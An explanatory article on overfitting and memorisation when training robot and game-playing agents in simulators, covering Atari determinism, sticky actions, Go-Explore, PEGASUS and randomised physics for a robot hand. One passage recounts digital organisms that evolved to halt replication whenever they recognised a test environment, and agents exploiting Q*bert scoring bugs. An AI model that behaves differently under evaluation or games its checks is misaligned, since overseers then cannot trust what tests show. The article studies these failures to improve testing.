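Jiang and colleagues also tested the policies on two real robot arms, with 30 attempts at each of three tasks per arm. On a Franka arm, average success rose from 51% to 80%, compared with 64.5% for WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a learned model without these defences. On a less precise AgileX arm, it rose from 15.5% to 29%, compared with 19% for WMPO. The Franka result is fairly good evidence that the defences help, but the difference from WMPO on the AgileX arm, 26 successes against 17 in 90 attempts, could be chance. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested much longer tasks or robots that move around, where prediction errors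 could build up further.

A learned simulator may still be better for training than a hand-built one. *World-Gymnast* (2026) judged policies trained in SIMPLER, a hand-built simulator, less suitable for real robots than policies trained in a learned one. However, *WorldSample* (2026) warns that relying heavily on generated episodes leaves a gap with reality, because the video may show impossible events or fail to follow the robot's commands. Its method trains on a real robot and supplements this with generated experience.

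*World4RL* (2025), which refined policies in a learned video model, reports the highest real-world success rate among these systems, an average of 93.3% on six tasks with a Franka arm. Each task had 20 attempts, all from the same robot pose and with the same arrangement of objects. A policy that had memorised one good movement per task could do well on this test, so the result provides little evidence about how the policies would perform if someone moved the objects.

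## Atari agents and digital organisms that could predict their test

One group of researchers wrote a program that does little but replay memorised movements in Atari games, and measured its scores with and without added randomness. The scores show how far a policy can get this way.

Researchers use the Arcade Learning Environment to compare learners on games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. It runs the original game code in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that the console had no source of randomness, so in almost every game the same button presses from the same start produce the same result. A reset can leave the emulator's timers and memory in slightly different states, so the environment includes code that makes every episode start identically.

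Some of these games still look random to a person. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain that programmers commonly used a short procedure that produces a fixed series of random-looking numbers from a starting value stored on the cartridge. The game advanced the series once per frame, even on the title screen, and people seldom press start on the same frame twice, so they usually begin play at a different point in the series. Other games used the player's actions as a source of randomness. A program that presses the same buttons on the same frames removes both sources, so the enemies in River Raid, whose movements depend on such numbers, move the same way every time.

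### The Brute

Machado and colleagues describe an algorithm called the Brute, which they designed to exploit this repeatability. It stores every sequence of actions it has played as a branching tree. After each episode, it works backwards from the end and updates the value of each action it took:

$$\hat q(h,a)=r(h,a)+\max_b \hat q(h',b)$$

Here $h$ is the history of the episode so far, $a$ is the next action, $r$ is the number of points the action earns immediately, and $h'$ is the history after it. Untried actions have a value of minus infinity. The value $\hat q$ is the highest score the Brute has found from that point. It may be too low, but in a deterministic game it is never too high, because the Brute can always replay the path that earned it. In the next episode, the Brute follows the best path it has found and occasionally tries a random action in search of a better one.

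The stored histories include screen images as well as actions, but in a deterministic game the images add no information because the actions already determine them. The Brute is therefore in effect an open-loop policy.

The table compares the Brute with DQN, which uses a neural network to choose actions from the screen image. Each score is an average over the last 100 episodes of a 50-million-frame training run. In the noisy version, which the researchers also used for training, the emulator had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action at each frame.

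| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, with noise | DQN, no noise | DQN, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without noise, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. In an earlier comparison with a different protocol, it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. With noise, the Brute lost between 62% and 100% of its score in every game, while DQN never lost more than 11%.

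Machado and colleagues conclude that noise substantially affected only the Brute. This slightly understates its effect on the third learner in the comparison, a simpler method with hand-designed visual features, which lost 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders. Some of that loss may reflect memorised play, but the noise may also make the games harder.

The Brute did badly in Freeway and Beam Rider even without noise. In a deterministic game, a good sequence of actions will work again, but the learner still has to find one. With noise, even finding one is no longer useful, because the chance of repeating a particular history shrinks exponentially with its length.

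### Random idle frames and human starts

One early remedy made the agent do nothing for a random number of frames at the start of each episode, usually up to 30, or half a second at the console's 60 frames per second. A single memorised sequence of actions then starts at the wrong moment in most episodes.

However, this creates only 31 possible starts, and nothing after the start is random. A learner that can tell the starts apart could store a sequence of actions for each and play the right one. It would have plenty of practice, since 50 million frames contain at least 2,700 episodes, or about 90 for each start. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well with idle frames, and that in Freeway the idle frames have no effect.

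Another remedy is to begin each episode at a random point from a recording of human play. This tests the agent in much more varied situations, but the list of starts is finite and the game is still fully predictable from each one. Scores become hard to compare, because a full game of Pong is worth up to 21 points and an agent that starts near the end cannot reach that total. The choice of starts can also favour one kind of agent.

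The random starts in the 1995 Khepera experiment had the same weakness, because the robot's exact right-angle turns remained repeatable. A predictable Atari game also lets an agent exploit bugs that need exact timing. Machado and colleagues give the example of Q\*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. Lehman and colleagues recount that an agent evolved at the University of Freiburg found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without starting the second. The platforms blinked and points kept accumulating, which raised the best known score for a learning program from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The bug seems to be in the game itself, so it is not strictly a simulator artefact, but a learner could exploit a badly simulated collision in the same way.

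### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues recommend adding randomness throughout the episode. At every frame, the emulator either executes the action the agent has chosen or repeats the last one it executed:

$$A_t=\begin{cases}a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma\\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma\end{cases}$$

Here $a_t$ is the chosen action, $A_t$ is the executed action, and $\varsigma$ is the stickiness, which they set to 0.25. A new action takes effect after a delay of $k$ frames with probability $(1-\varsigma)\varsigma^k$. The average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds. Their agents held each action for five frames, so only about one action in a thousand never took effect.

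Such short delays barely hinder an agent that watches the screen, but they soon disrupt a memorised sequence. The chance that ten changes of action all take effect on the intended frame is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%, and for fifty changes it is about one in 1.8 million. Some late presses make no difference, but in games that use the player's actions as a source of randomness, a single delay can change what the enemies do afterwards.

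Other ways to add noise during an episode are harsher than sticky actions. The emulator could replace some actions with random ones, but in Q\*bert a single wrong jump can send the player off the pyramid. It could instead make each action last for a random number of frames, but then the agent can't react until the action ends. With sticky actions, the agent can choose a new action at any time. If it releases the joystick before landing near an edge, the last jump is unlikely to repeat for long enough to carry it over.

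Hausknecht and Stone had already compared several kinds of noise in 61 games. They tested neural networks evolved in the deterministic games and others evolved with 0.5% of their actions chosen at random. The first group scored higher without noise, but its scores fell drastically when as few as 0.5% of actions were random. Randomly repeating actions lowered the scores of these memorising networks just as much but had very little effect on the others.

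They also tried up to 499 idle frames at the start, which hurt both groups so much that they thought the method might be too harsh. The networks had evolved without idle frames, so these starts were unfamiliar to them, whereas a learner that meets the same starts throughout training can adapt to each one. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the view that random starts are too weak.

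Sticky actions don't affect a policy that always presses the same button, because repeating its last action changes nothing. They would probably also not stop a second Q\*bert bug that the Freiburg agent found, in which it lured an enemy into jumping off the pyramid with it, collected the points and, for some reason, did not lose a life. If the trick works with ordinary timing, it exploits a systematic error, like the spring that gained energy in every draw.

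### The dispute over Go-Explore

Go-Explore, a method that Uber AI Labs announced in November 2018, starts training without added noise, even though determinism lets a learner memorise. The team developed it for Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, two games in which rewards are so rare that random play almost never finds any.

*Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) describes a two-phase algorithm. In the first phase, the program keeps an archive of situations it has reached. It loads the saved game from one of them and presses random buttons to see what it can reach next. If it finds a better route to a situation, it replaces the stored one. This phase doesn't need a neural network, and it produces sequences of actions that fail after even a slight change.

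The second phase trains a neural network to achieve the same results under noise. The network first practises from a point near the end of a recorded solution, then from earlier points as it succeeds. In the announced results, the only noise was up to 30 idle frames at the start of the game.

Irpan (2018) raised two objections within about a day. The first was that the announcement compared Go-Explore's scores, which came from games without sticky actions, with a rival method's scores from games with them. The team responded in December by testing its finished networks with sticky actions, then training new ones with sticky actions in the second phase. The table shows average scores on Montezuma's Revenge. The last column is for a version whose archive used extra information about the game, such as the current room and the number of keys held.

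| Noise in the second phase | Noise in the test | Without extra information | With extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle frames | Idle frames | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| Idle frames | Sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 |
| Sticky actions | Sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 |

The team's note swaps the two scores in the middle row, probably by mistake. If the table lists them correctly, sticky actions cut the original networks' scores by 45% and 85%. Training with sticky actions recovered nearly all of the first loss and about half of the second. The networks trained with random starts evidently relied on a predictable game, even though they could see the screen. All the scores in the table still exceeded the rival's 11,347.

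Irpan's second objection was that the deterministic phase may find solutions that noise makes impossible. He imagined an archer with two targets, a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and a wide one worth 50. Suppose the bullseyes have radii of 1 cm and 10 cm, and wind scatters the arrows with a standard deviation of 5 cm in each direction. An archer aiming at the tiny bullseye hits it 2% of the time and averages 2 points per arrow. Aiming at the wide one averages 43. A search without wind would choose the tiny bullseye, and the second phase would then have to learn a shot that wind makes almost impossible.

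The Go-Explore team argues that how a learner finds a solution doesn't matter if the final policy is reliable. Engineers can usually make a simulator deterministic for the search and noisy afterwards, and the search can supply several solutions in case some are too fragile. The team used four recorded solutions at a time for the basic version and ten for the version with extra information.

Results from Pitfall don't settle the argument. The first phase found solutions worth more than 60,000 points, but the second reliably reproduced only those worth about 21,000. The longer solutions may have been too fragile, which would fit Irpan's example. The team suspects instead that the network couldn't distinguish rooms that look identical. After training with sticky actions, one network scored 64,616 points from a recording worth only 22,505, so the second phase can also improve on the recordings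 it starts from.

For robots, Irpan's objection is more serious, because a deterministic search rewards simulator exploits as readily as good movements. If every solution in the archive relied on a bug like the one that threw Sims's jumpers into the air, a noisy second phase would have nothing useful to learn from. Irpan also doubted how deterministic physics simulators are.

The team conceded that some learners, such as those that train directly on a real robot, face noise from the start. It proposed separate benchmarks, one with noise only in the test and one with noise in training as well. The rival method still held the record on the second. *First return, then explore* (2020) presents a later version that trains a policy to return to a chosen situation, so the program no longer has to load a saved game.

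Deterministic search is less controversial when the only question is whether a solution exists. *Providing Rapid Design Feedback for 3D Obstacle Course Games* (2026) uses Go-Explore to check whether game levels are solvable. Its levels are deterministic except for how the simulator resolves collisions, so repeating the trained policy from the same state would probably give the same result. The program therefore tries the policy only once from each new state and then switches to random actions.

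### Food after poison

The Atari agents memorised sequences from earlier episodes, but a policy can also predict a test from what it observes during the current episode, as in the food-and-poison experiment from the first section. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune ran that experiment to study catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge when it learns a new task. Food and poison alternated, so their evolved networks alternated between eating and abstaining.

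These were feedback policies, since each decision depended on the last reward. They ignored most of the input from the sensors that identified the objects, so noise in those sensors would hardly have affected them. Showing that a policy responds to its sensors therefore does not show that it has learned the task.

Randomising the order solved the problem, but the method of randomising matters. Suppose the program shuffles five food items and five poisonous ones. If the first object is food, only four of the remaining nine are, so the chance that the next one is food falls from 50% to 44%. A network that has kept count can predict the last object with certainty. If it finds out after each object which kind it was, it can get about 6.5 out of ten right on average by always guessing the more common remaining kind, without learning anything about the objects themselves. Tossing a coin for each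 object removes this advantage, though the mix will sometimes be uneven.

### Organisms that stopped replicating during a test

Charles Ofria's digital organisms were small programs that copied themselves and competed for computing time. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so replicated faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, separately from the benefit of performing tasks. Lehman and colleagues recount that he tried to block every mutation that sped up replication.

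Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Replication rates stayed constant at first, as he expected, but later began to rise.

The test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and some organisms evolved to halt their replication when they received those inputs. The test measured no replication in these organisms, but they replicated quickly in the normal environment, where the inputs were different. This could happen without any organism understanding the test, because the system deleted fast mutants that behaved the same in both environments and left those whose code happened to respond differently.

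Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones, so the organisms could no longer recognise the test. This helped, but replication rates continued to rise. Some organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and the survivors then replicated faster in the normal environment.

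A small advantage can make up for the losses from such a gamble. If half of the mutants are lost in the test, but the survivors double in number eleven times while their competitors double ten times, the extra doubling makes up for the loss. From then on, the mutants pull ahead.

Repeating the test would catch many of these organisms but not all. One that performs a task half the time would pass ten tests about once in a thousand attempts. One that performs it 5% of the time would pass all ten 60% of the time, though it would also gain less from the task. Ofria eventually stopped relying on a separate test and instead tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment, deleting any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

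### When a disturbance is unpredictable

A disturbance is unpredictable if nothing the policy has observed, and nothing that training could have memorised, changes its probabilities. In symbols, the condition is

$$P(w_t\mid h_t,M)=P(w_t)$$

for every possible value of the disturbance $w_t$. Here $h_t$ is everything the policy has observed before the disturbance acts, and $M$ is everything that training could have stored from earlier episodes. The table applies the condition to four kinds of random event.

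| Event | Probability without further information | Probability given what the learner knows |
|---|---|---|
| Next object is food, strict alternation | 50% | 0% or 100% after the last reward |
| Next object is food, ten shuffled objects | 50% | 44% if the first was food |
| Next object is food, a coin toss each time | 50% | 50% |
| Emulator repeats the last action, sticky actions | 25% | 25% |

Idle frames at the start satisfy the condition only until the first image appears. If that image reveals how many idle frames there were, the rest of the game is predictable. Ofria's first test did not meet the condition because its inputs never changed.

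The condition applies only before the disturbance acts. A walking policy may therefore infer a floor's friction from how its feet slip, because it could do the same on a real floor.

A learner can also use the probabilities of random events it can't predict, as the 1995 light seeker did with its doubled sensor noise. Ofria's organisms likewise got through the randomised test without knowing which inputs would come next.

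Ordinary simulators generate pseudo-random numbers from a seed. These are sufficient as long as the learner can't observe the generator's internal state and that state differs between episodes. The Atari games met only the first condition, because their generators always started from the same state.

Hiding the state matters because some generators are easy to predict from their output. *Recovering the state of xorshift128* (Cook, 2026) shows that four consecutive outputs of one simple generator are enough to calculate all later ones. In *Cracking Random Number Generators using Machine Learning*, Hassan (2021) trained a neural network to predict the same generator's outputs from earlier ones, without the seed. Cook still considers the generator suitable for many simulations, though disastrous for cryptography.

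A robot policy would have a much harder task than Hassan's network, because it senses only the effects of the random numbers. With a stickiness of 25%, each frame reveals on average at most 0.81 bits about the generator, whose state has 128 bits. An agent would therefore need at least 158 frames in which it could tell whether the action had stuck, and would then have to reconstruct the state from them. If training reuses a small set of seeds, the agent doesn't need to reconstruct the state, because training can fit the policy directly to each set of draws.

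## Controllers trained on a limited set of random draws

The number of draws needed to prevent such memorising depends on how much the policy can store. An open-loop policy, for example, can store only one sequence of actions. Suppose that at every step a push comes from the left or the right with equal probability, and the policy has to guess the side in advance. Training replays $N$ recorded sequences of pushes. The best open-loop policy guesses, for each step, the side that was more common in the recordings. If $L$ recordings have a push from the left at that step and $R$ have one from the right, its average success rate is

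$$\frac12+\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|L-R|}{2N}\;\approx\;\frac12+\frac{0.4}{\sqrt N}$$

The table compares it with a feedback policy that senses each push as it begins and gets the side right 90% of the time.

| Recorded sequences | Memorised guesses, on the recordings | Memorised guesses, on new sequences | Feedback, on either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 62% | 50% | 90% |
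| 100 | 54% | 50% | 90% |

Feedback performs worse only when there is a single recording. With a poorer sensor that is right 60% of the time, it would perform worse whenever there were fewer than 16 recordings.

A policy that senses and remembers past pushes could memorise far more, because it could work out which recording it is in. With 100 recordings, the first ten pushes identify the recording about nine times in ten, and the policy can then predict the remaining pushes. Even with 10,000 recordings, twenty pushes are enough 99 times in 100. Such a policy is limited by its storage, since 10,000 sequences of 100 pushes contain a million random choices.

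### Why the best training score is too high

The memorised guesses are a case of simulation optimisation bias, which the first section stated as an inequality. The proof is short. Let $J(\theta)$ be a policy's expected score over all possible draws and $\hat J_n(\theta)$ its average score on $n$ sampled draws. On any given sample, the best policy for that sample scores at least as well as any other policy $\theta$:

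$$\max_{\theta'}\hat J_n(\theta')\ge\hat J_n(\theta)$$

Now average both sides over all possible samples. The right-hand side becomes $J(\theta)$. Since the result holds for every $\theta$, it also holds for the policy with the highest expected score:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\theta'}\hat J_n(\theta')\big]\ge\max_\theta J(\theta)$$

The bias is the difference between the two sides. In the guessing task it is 50 percentage points with one recording, 12 with ten and 4 with a hundred. Adding draws never increases it, because an average over $n+1$ draws is also the average of $n+1$ smaller averages, each leaving out one draw. A single policy used for all these smaller samples can't do better than a separate policy chosen for each.

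*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the bias with a catapult that will shoot a person straight up, on Venus with 70% probability and otherwise on Mars. The person chooses only how far to stretch the spring and wants to fly as low as possible, but the spring goes slack at a different point on each planet. After a single draw, the best choice is that planet's slack point, which gives a predicted height of zero. The best choice for both planets together gives an average height of about 30 metres. With 30 draws, the predicted height is still about 0.9 metres too low on average.

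### Adding draws until the gap is small

The same paper uses this reasoning to decide when to stop training. Its algorithm, SPOTA, estimates the optimality gap, which is how far a policy's expected score falls below the best achievable one. It works in rounds:

1. Draw a set of simulators (five in the first round) and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw a smaller new set (one simulator in the first round) and train a reference policy on it, starting from the candidate. Do this 20 times, with new draws each time.
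3. Run the candidate and each reference in that reference's own simulators, with the same starting states and sensor noise, and record how far the candidate falls behind.
4. Resample these differences 1,000 times to get an upper limit that the true gap should exceed only about 5% of the time. If the limit is above a chosen threshold, start another round with more draws.

Each reference has an advantage over the candidate because it was trained on the draws used for the comparison. The estimated gap therefore tends to be too large, which is safer than underestimating it. But this relies on training producing good references, since a badly trained one makes the candidate look better than it is.

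Estimating the gap takes a lot of computation. Each round trains 21 policies, and only about a fifth of the simulated experience goes into the candidate. The paper acknowledges that training a single policy on all of the experience would probably make that policy more robust, but would provide no estimate of the gap.

The team tested SPOTA on two small machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to balance a pole. The randomised simulators varied masses, friction, motor properties and gravity, and delayed commands by up to 60 milliseconds on the ball balancer and 20 on the cart. A policy could earn at most one point per step, over episodes of up to 2,000 steps for the ball and 2,500 for the pole. Training stopped when the upper limit on the gap fell below 50 points for the ball and 60 for the pole. Its final values were 46 and 55.

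In simulation, the researchers changed one parameter at a time and ran 360 episodes at each setting. SPOTA kept its performance over a wider range of ball masses, friction values and delays than a policy trained in a single simulator. EPOpt, an earlier method that concentrates on the draws where the policy scores worst, also did, but it lost some performance under normal conditions. All the policies were equally insensitive to the radius of a motor gear.

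The policy trained in a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation but failed in 38 of 40 trials on the real ball balancer and in all ten on the real cart. The policies trained with randomisation succeeded in most trials, although every policy lost more performance on the cart than on the ball balancer. The team suspected that the cause was a badly worn plastic gear that the simulator did not model.

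These trials are good evidence for randomising the simulator but weak evidence for SPOTA's stopping rule. EPOpt, which doesn't use that rule, also transferred, and the team did not test whether policies with a smaller estimated gap transferred better to the real machines. The estimate also assumes that the real machine is one of the possible draws. If every simulated spring gained energy, the candidate and all the references could exploit the error equally well, and the estimated gap would be close to zero.

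### The case for reusing draws

Testing every policy on new draws makes it hard to tell which of two policies is better. Suppose one policy is truly better by one point, scores have a standard deviation of ten points across draws, and each policy is tested on 30 draws. If the draws are separate, the better policy gets the higher average score only about 65% of the time. If both policies are tested on the same 30 draws and their scores have a correlation of 0.95, it does so 96% of the time.

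Muratore and colleagues trace this technique, called common random numbers, to the 1950s. Ng and Jordan (2000), in *PEGASUS*, built a training method on it. Most simulators already calculate the next state $s'$ from the current state $s$, the action $a$ and one or more random numbers $p$:

$$s'=g(s,a,p)$$

PEGASUS draws all the random numbers for $m$ episodes, called scenarios, before training starts and reuses them for every policy. A policy's average score then depends only on its parameters, so standard optimisation methods can search for the values that maximise it.

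The danger is that the search will fit the scenarios themselves. Ng and Jordan's answer is to use enough scenarios for the range of policies the search can choose from. For a finite set of $K$ policies whose scores lie between 0 and 1, a standard result in statistics gives a sufficient number:

$$m\ge\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}$$

With that many scenarios, there is at least a $1-\delta$ probability that every policy's average score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true expected score. The policy with the highest average is then at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one, because its average can be up to $\varepsilon$ too high and the best policy's up to $\varepsilon$ too low. For 65,536 policies, with both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.05, about 3,000 scenarios are enough. Doubling the number of policies adds about 140 scenarios.

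When the set of policies is infinite, Ng and Jordan replace the number of policies with a measure of how flexible they are, which is in effect how much they can memorise. If there are two possible actions, this measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of situations for which the set contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. The number of scenarios needed grows no faster than a fixed power of this dimension and does not depend on how many states the simulator has.

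However, limiting the policies is not always enough. Ng and Jordan construct a game with infinitely many actions in which every action wins half the time. Each policy always takes the same action, so it needs no memory or sensors. Each action loses on a different half of the possible random numbers, and these halves occur in every conceivable pattern. For any finite list of scenarios, some action therefore has a losing half that contains none of the numbers on the list. That action wins every scenario on the list but only half of all new games.

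The fault comes from how this simulator uses its random numbers. If every action lost whenever the number was below one half, the odds would be the same, but no action could look better than another. Two simulators with identical probabilities can therefore need different numbers of draws. Ng and Jordan prove a second bound, for infinite sets of actions, which requires the simulator to respond smoothly to changes and to be simple in a precise sense.

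### A maze, a bicycle and a helicopter

Ng and Jordan first tested PEGASUS on a five-by-five grid. An agent had to travel from one corner to the opposite corner, seeing only which neighbouring squares were walls, and 20% of its moves went in a random direction. With eight possible observations and four moves, there were 65,536 policies, so the program could try them all. Far fewer scenarios than the 3,000 or so in the example above were enough to produce good policies, and more scenarios brought the result close to the best possible. When the researchers scrambled the way the simulator used its random numbers, the results got slightly worse, as the theory predicts.

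In the second test, a simulated bicycle had to reach a goal one kilometre away. The policy had 30 adjustable weights, and training used 30 scenarios. The researchers trained ten policies and tested each on 50 rides. The longest of the 500 rides was about 1.07 km, whereas an earlier method had typically needed about 7 km. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixed draws, because the two methods also differed in other ways, such as how they represented actions.

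In *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Kim and colleagues used PEGASUS to control a real Yamaha R-50, a helicopter about 3.6 metres long. They fitted a random model of its motion to 339 seconds of flight by a human pilot and tested it on another 140 seconds. They worried in particular that the model's errors might be correlated over time, which would make the real disturbances larger than predicted, so they checked that the recorded flight rarely left the range the model allowed.

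Training used 30 simulated flights of 35 seconds each, with the random numbers held fixed. When the researchers used new random numbers for every evaluation, the search found no reasonable controller. The PEGASUS controller kept the helicopter stable on its first flight and hovered more steadily than a pilot trained and licensed by Yamaha. An extended version flew three manoeuvres from the hardest class of a model-helicopter competition. *Inverted Autonomous Helicopter Flight Via Reinforcement Learning* reports sustained upside-down flight with a controller that also came from a model learned from flight data.

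Thirty draws were enough for a real helicopter because the controller was a small network. The researchers had chosen its connections by hand, and it calculated its commands from the helicopter's current state. The 30 flights contained 52,500 time steps of random disturbances, far too many for such a network to memorise, though a large network might have been able to fit them.

### Mazes that large networks memorised

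In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) measured the capacity of larger networks to memorise. Their agents moved through grid mazes, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding those with negative ones. A seed determined each maze, and training and testing used separate seeds. The highest possible score was 2.1.

In a second version, they reversed the sign of each object's reward with 50% probability. Each training maze kept the same reversals whenever it came up again, but the reversals followed no rule that would help in a new maze, so agents could succeed only by memorising. The table shows the average scores of the three best agents that used convolutional networks, a common design for processing images.

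| Training mazes | Normal rewards, training mazes | Normal rewards, new mazes | Random rewards, training mazes | Random rewards, new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, the training score was perfect in every row, so it did not show how well an agent would do in a new maze. The agents could also memorise the random rewards of 1,000 mazes almost perfectly, but they began to run out of capacity at 10,000.

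Convolutional networks also scored higher in new mazes than fully connected networks. After training on 100 normal mazes, they scored 1.2, compared with 0.9 for fully connected networks. After 1,000 mazes, they scored 2.0, compared with 1.6. Unlike fully connected networks, convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere in the image, which suits a game where an object is worth the same wherever it is.

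Zhang and colleagues then tried two kinds of randomness from the Atari research, random starting positions and sticky actions. Training with either or both slightly improved scores in new mazes, but the agents still learned random rewards almost perfectly. Adding the randomness only during testing did not reveal memorising either, because agents trained without it still scored highly in the training mazes, even if they failed in new ones.

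Sticky actions had exposed the Brute because it played a fixed sequence of moves. The maze agents could see where they were, so if a repeated move took one off its route, it could still recognise the maze and head for the objects it had learned to collect. Randomness during an episode therefore doesn't make up for having too few mazes, because it stops the learner from memorising a sequence of moves but not from memorising the mazes and their rewards.

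### How many draws different tasks need

The number of draws needed varies widely even among simple simulated tasks. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* tested policies for several tasks on 100 new seeds each. A policy balancing a pole on a cart did not overfit when it received four exact numbers for position and motion, but did when it received images. About ten training seeds were enough for Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that must swing itself up. Five were enough for an arm throwing a ball into a box at a random location. When the researchers put out five boxes and told the policy which one to hit, even 100 training seeds were too few.

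The same paper also describes agents trained to uncover parts of a photograph or handwritten digit and then classify it. A gap between training and test scores remained even after training on 10,000 handwritten digits. The researchers suggest that common simulated tasks need so few seeds because they contain little noise and few misleading patterns. A designer who adds realistic camera images to a simulator may therefore need more random draws than before.

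*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) argues that generalising from a few settings is impossible without enough structure or prior information. In the guessing task, for example, a policy cannot learn where the next push will come from, however many earlier pushes are recorded. Physical parameters usually have more structure. If a robot walks well at two similar friction values, it will probably also walk well at values between them.

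More draws may not help if random sampling rarely produces the situations that matter. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) trained agents on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, and tested them on hand-designed levels. On twelve of these levels, agents trained on purely random levels solved none. Agents trained with ACCEL, which selects useful training levels and makes small changes to them, solved an average of 65%. Those trained with PLR, which selects levels but does not change them, solved 51%.

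Unlike memorising, this failure could occur even in an agent that does well on new random levels, because the hand-designed puzzles probably differ a great deal from random ones. A robot designer faces a similar problem if ordinary draws almost never combine, say, a slippery floor and a worn motor.

### Testing on unseen draws

Zhang and colleagues recommend separate training and test sets even when the environment is noisy. The simplest way to do this is to divide the seeds into two groups before training and never train on the second. The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further by training in a limited number of environments and testing across a distribution of unseen ones. The difference between the average training and test scores measures how much the policy depends on the particular draws used in training. In the guessing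 task with ten recordings, this difference would be 12 percentage points for the memorised guesses and zero for feedback.

The test has to change whatever the policy could have memorised. New sensor noise on a training terrain does not show whether the policy has memorised that terrain, just as new starting positions in the training mazes did not reveal which agents had memorised the mazes. If a simulator randomises terrain, masses and noise, the test episodes need unseen values of all three. A designer can then change one at a time to find out which the policy has memorised.

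Testing on more draws gives a more precise result. A policy that succeeds on 90 of 100 unseen draws has a true success rate of roughly 84% to 96%. When comparing several policies, it helps to test them all on the same unseen draws, for the same reason that PEGASUS reuses its scenarios.

Choosing a policy by its test score reintroduces the bias. Suppose training produces 100 versions of a policy, each with a true success rate of 80%, and each version is tested on its own 20 draws. The chance that at least one version succeeds on all 20 of its draws is about 69%. A designer who picks that version should test it again on a third set of draws that was not used to choose it.

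Test draws can also come from outside the training range. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a benchmark by Packer and colleagues that trains and tests policies on different parameter ranges, to measure how well they cope with values between and beyond those they trained on. For a robot, this gives some idea of how a policy will perform if the designer has guessed the friction range wrongly. But these draws come from the same simulator, so a policy that exploits an error present in every version will still do well until the designer tests it in a second physics engine or on the robot.

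## A robot hand trained on randomised physics

In 2018 and 2019, OpenAI tested randomised simulators by training policies for a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation. The hand depends on contact at almost every moment, and contact is one of the weak points of simulated physics. OpenAI then counted successes on the real hand for policies trained with and without each kind of randomness.

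### From random images to random physics

The hand experiments built on two earlier ideas. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network on randomised simulator images, and it could then locate real objects. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) randomised the simulator's dynamics so that a policy would also work on systems that move somewhat differently. Muratore and colleagues see direct changes to the simulator's parameters as the main difference between recent methods and those of the 1990s, though Jakobi had already made such changes on a small scale by randomising corridor widths and sensor ranges in a maze simulation.

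Randomising images with colour patterns that no real object has can make an object detector more robust. But Muratore and colleagues found no sign in the research that physically impossible dynamics, such as negative masses, are useful.

Randomising the simulated images used in training can greatly reduce a network's error on real ones. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a network to estimate a cube's position and orientation from three cameras. Without randomised images, its orientation error was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images, about the same as random guessing, which averages about 126 degrees. With randomised images, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

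### Turning a block in the palm

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has 24 tendon-driven joints. The hand had to turn a block on its palm to within 0.4 radians (23 degrees) of a target orientation, after which it got a new target. A trial on the real hand ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets.

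The team simulated the hand in MuJoCo and fitted 264 model parameters to a few minutes of recorded finger movements. The model was still rough because it turned the joints directly instead of pulling on tendons, and its contacts did not deform as soft fingertips do.

The team didn't give the policy the readings from the hand's touch sensors. Each sensor measures the pressure of fluid in a small balloon, and its reading also depends on temperature and air pressure, which would have been hard to simulate. Jakobi had dealt with a similar problem by making his simulated floor unreliable, but leaving out a sensor is simpler because the policy can't depend on readings it doesn't receive.

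The table lists the main things the program varied. The policy chose a new command every 80 milliseconds, and each command counts as one step.

| Feature | Range | When redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the block | 95–105% of normal | Every episode |
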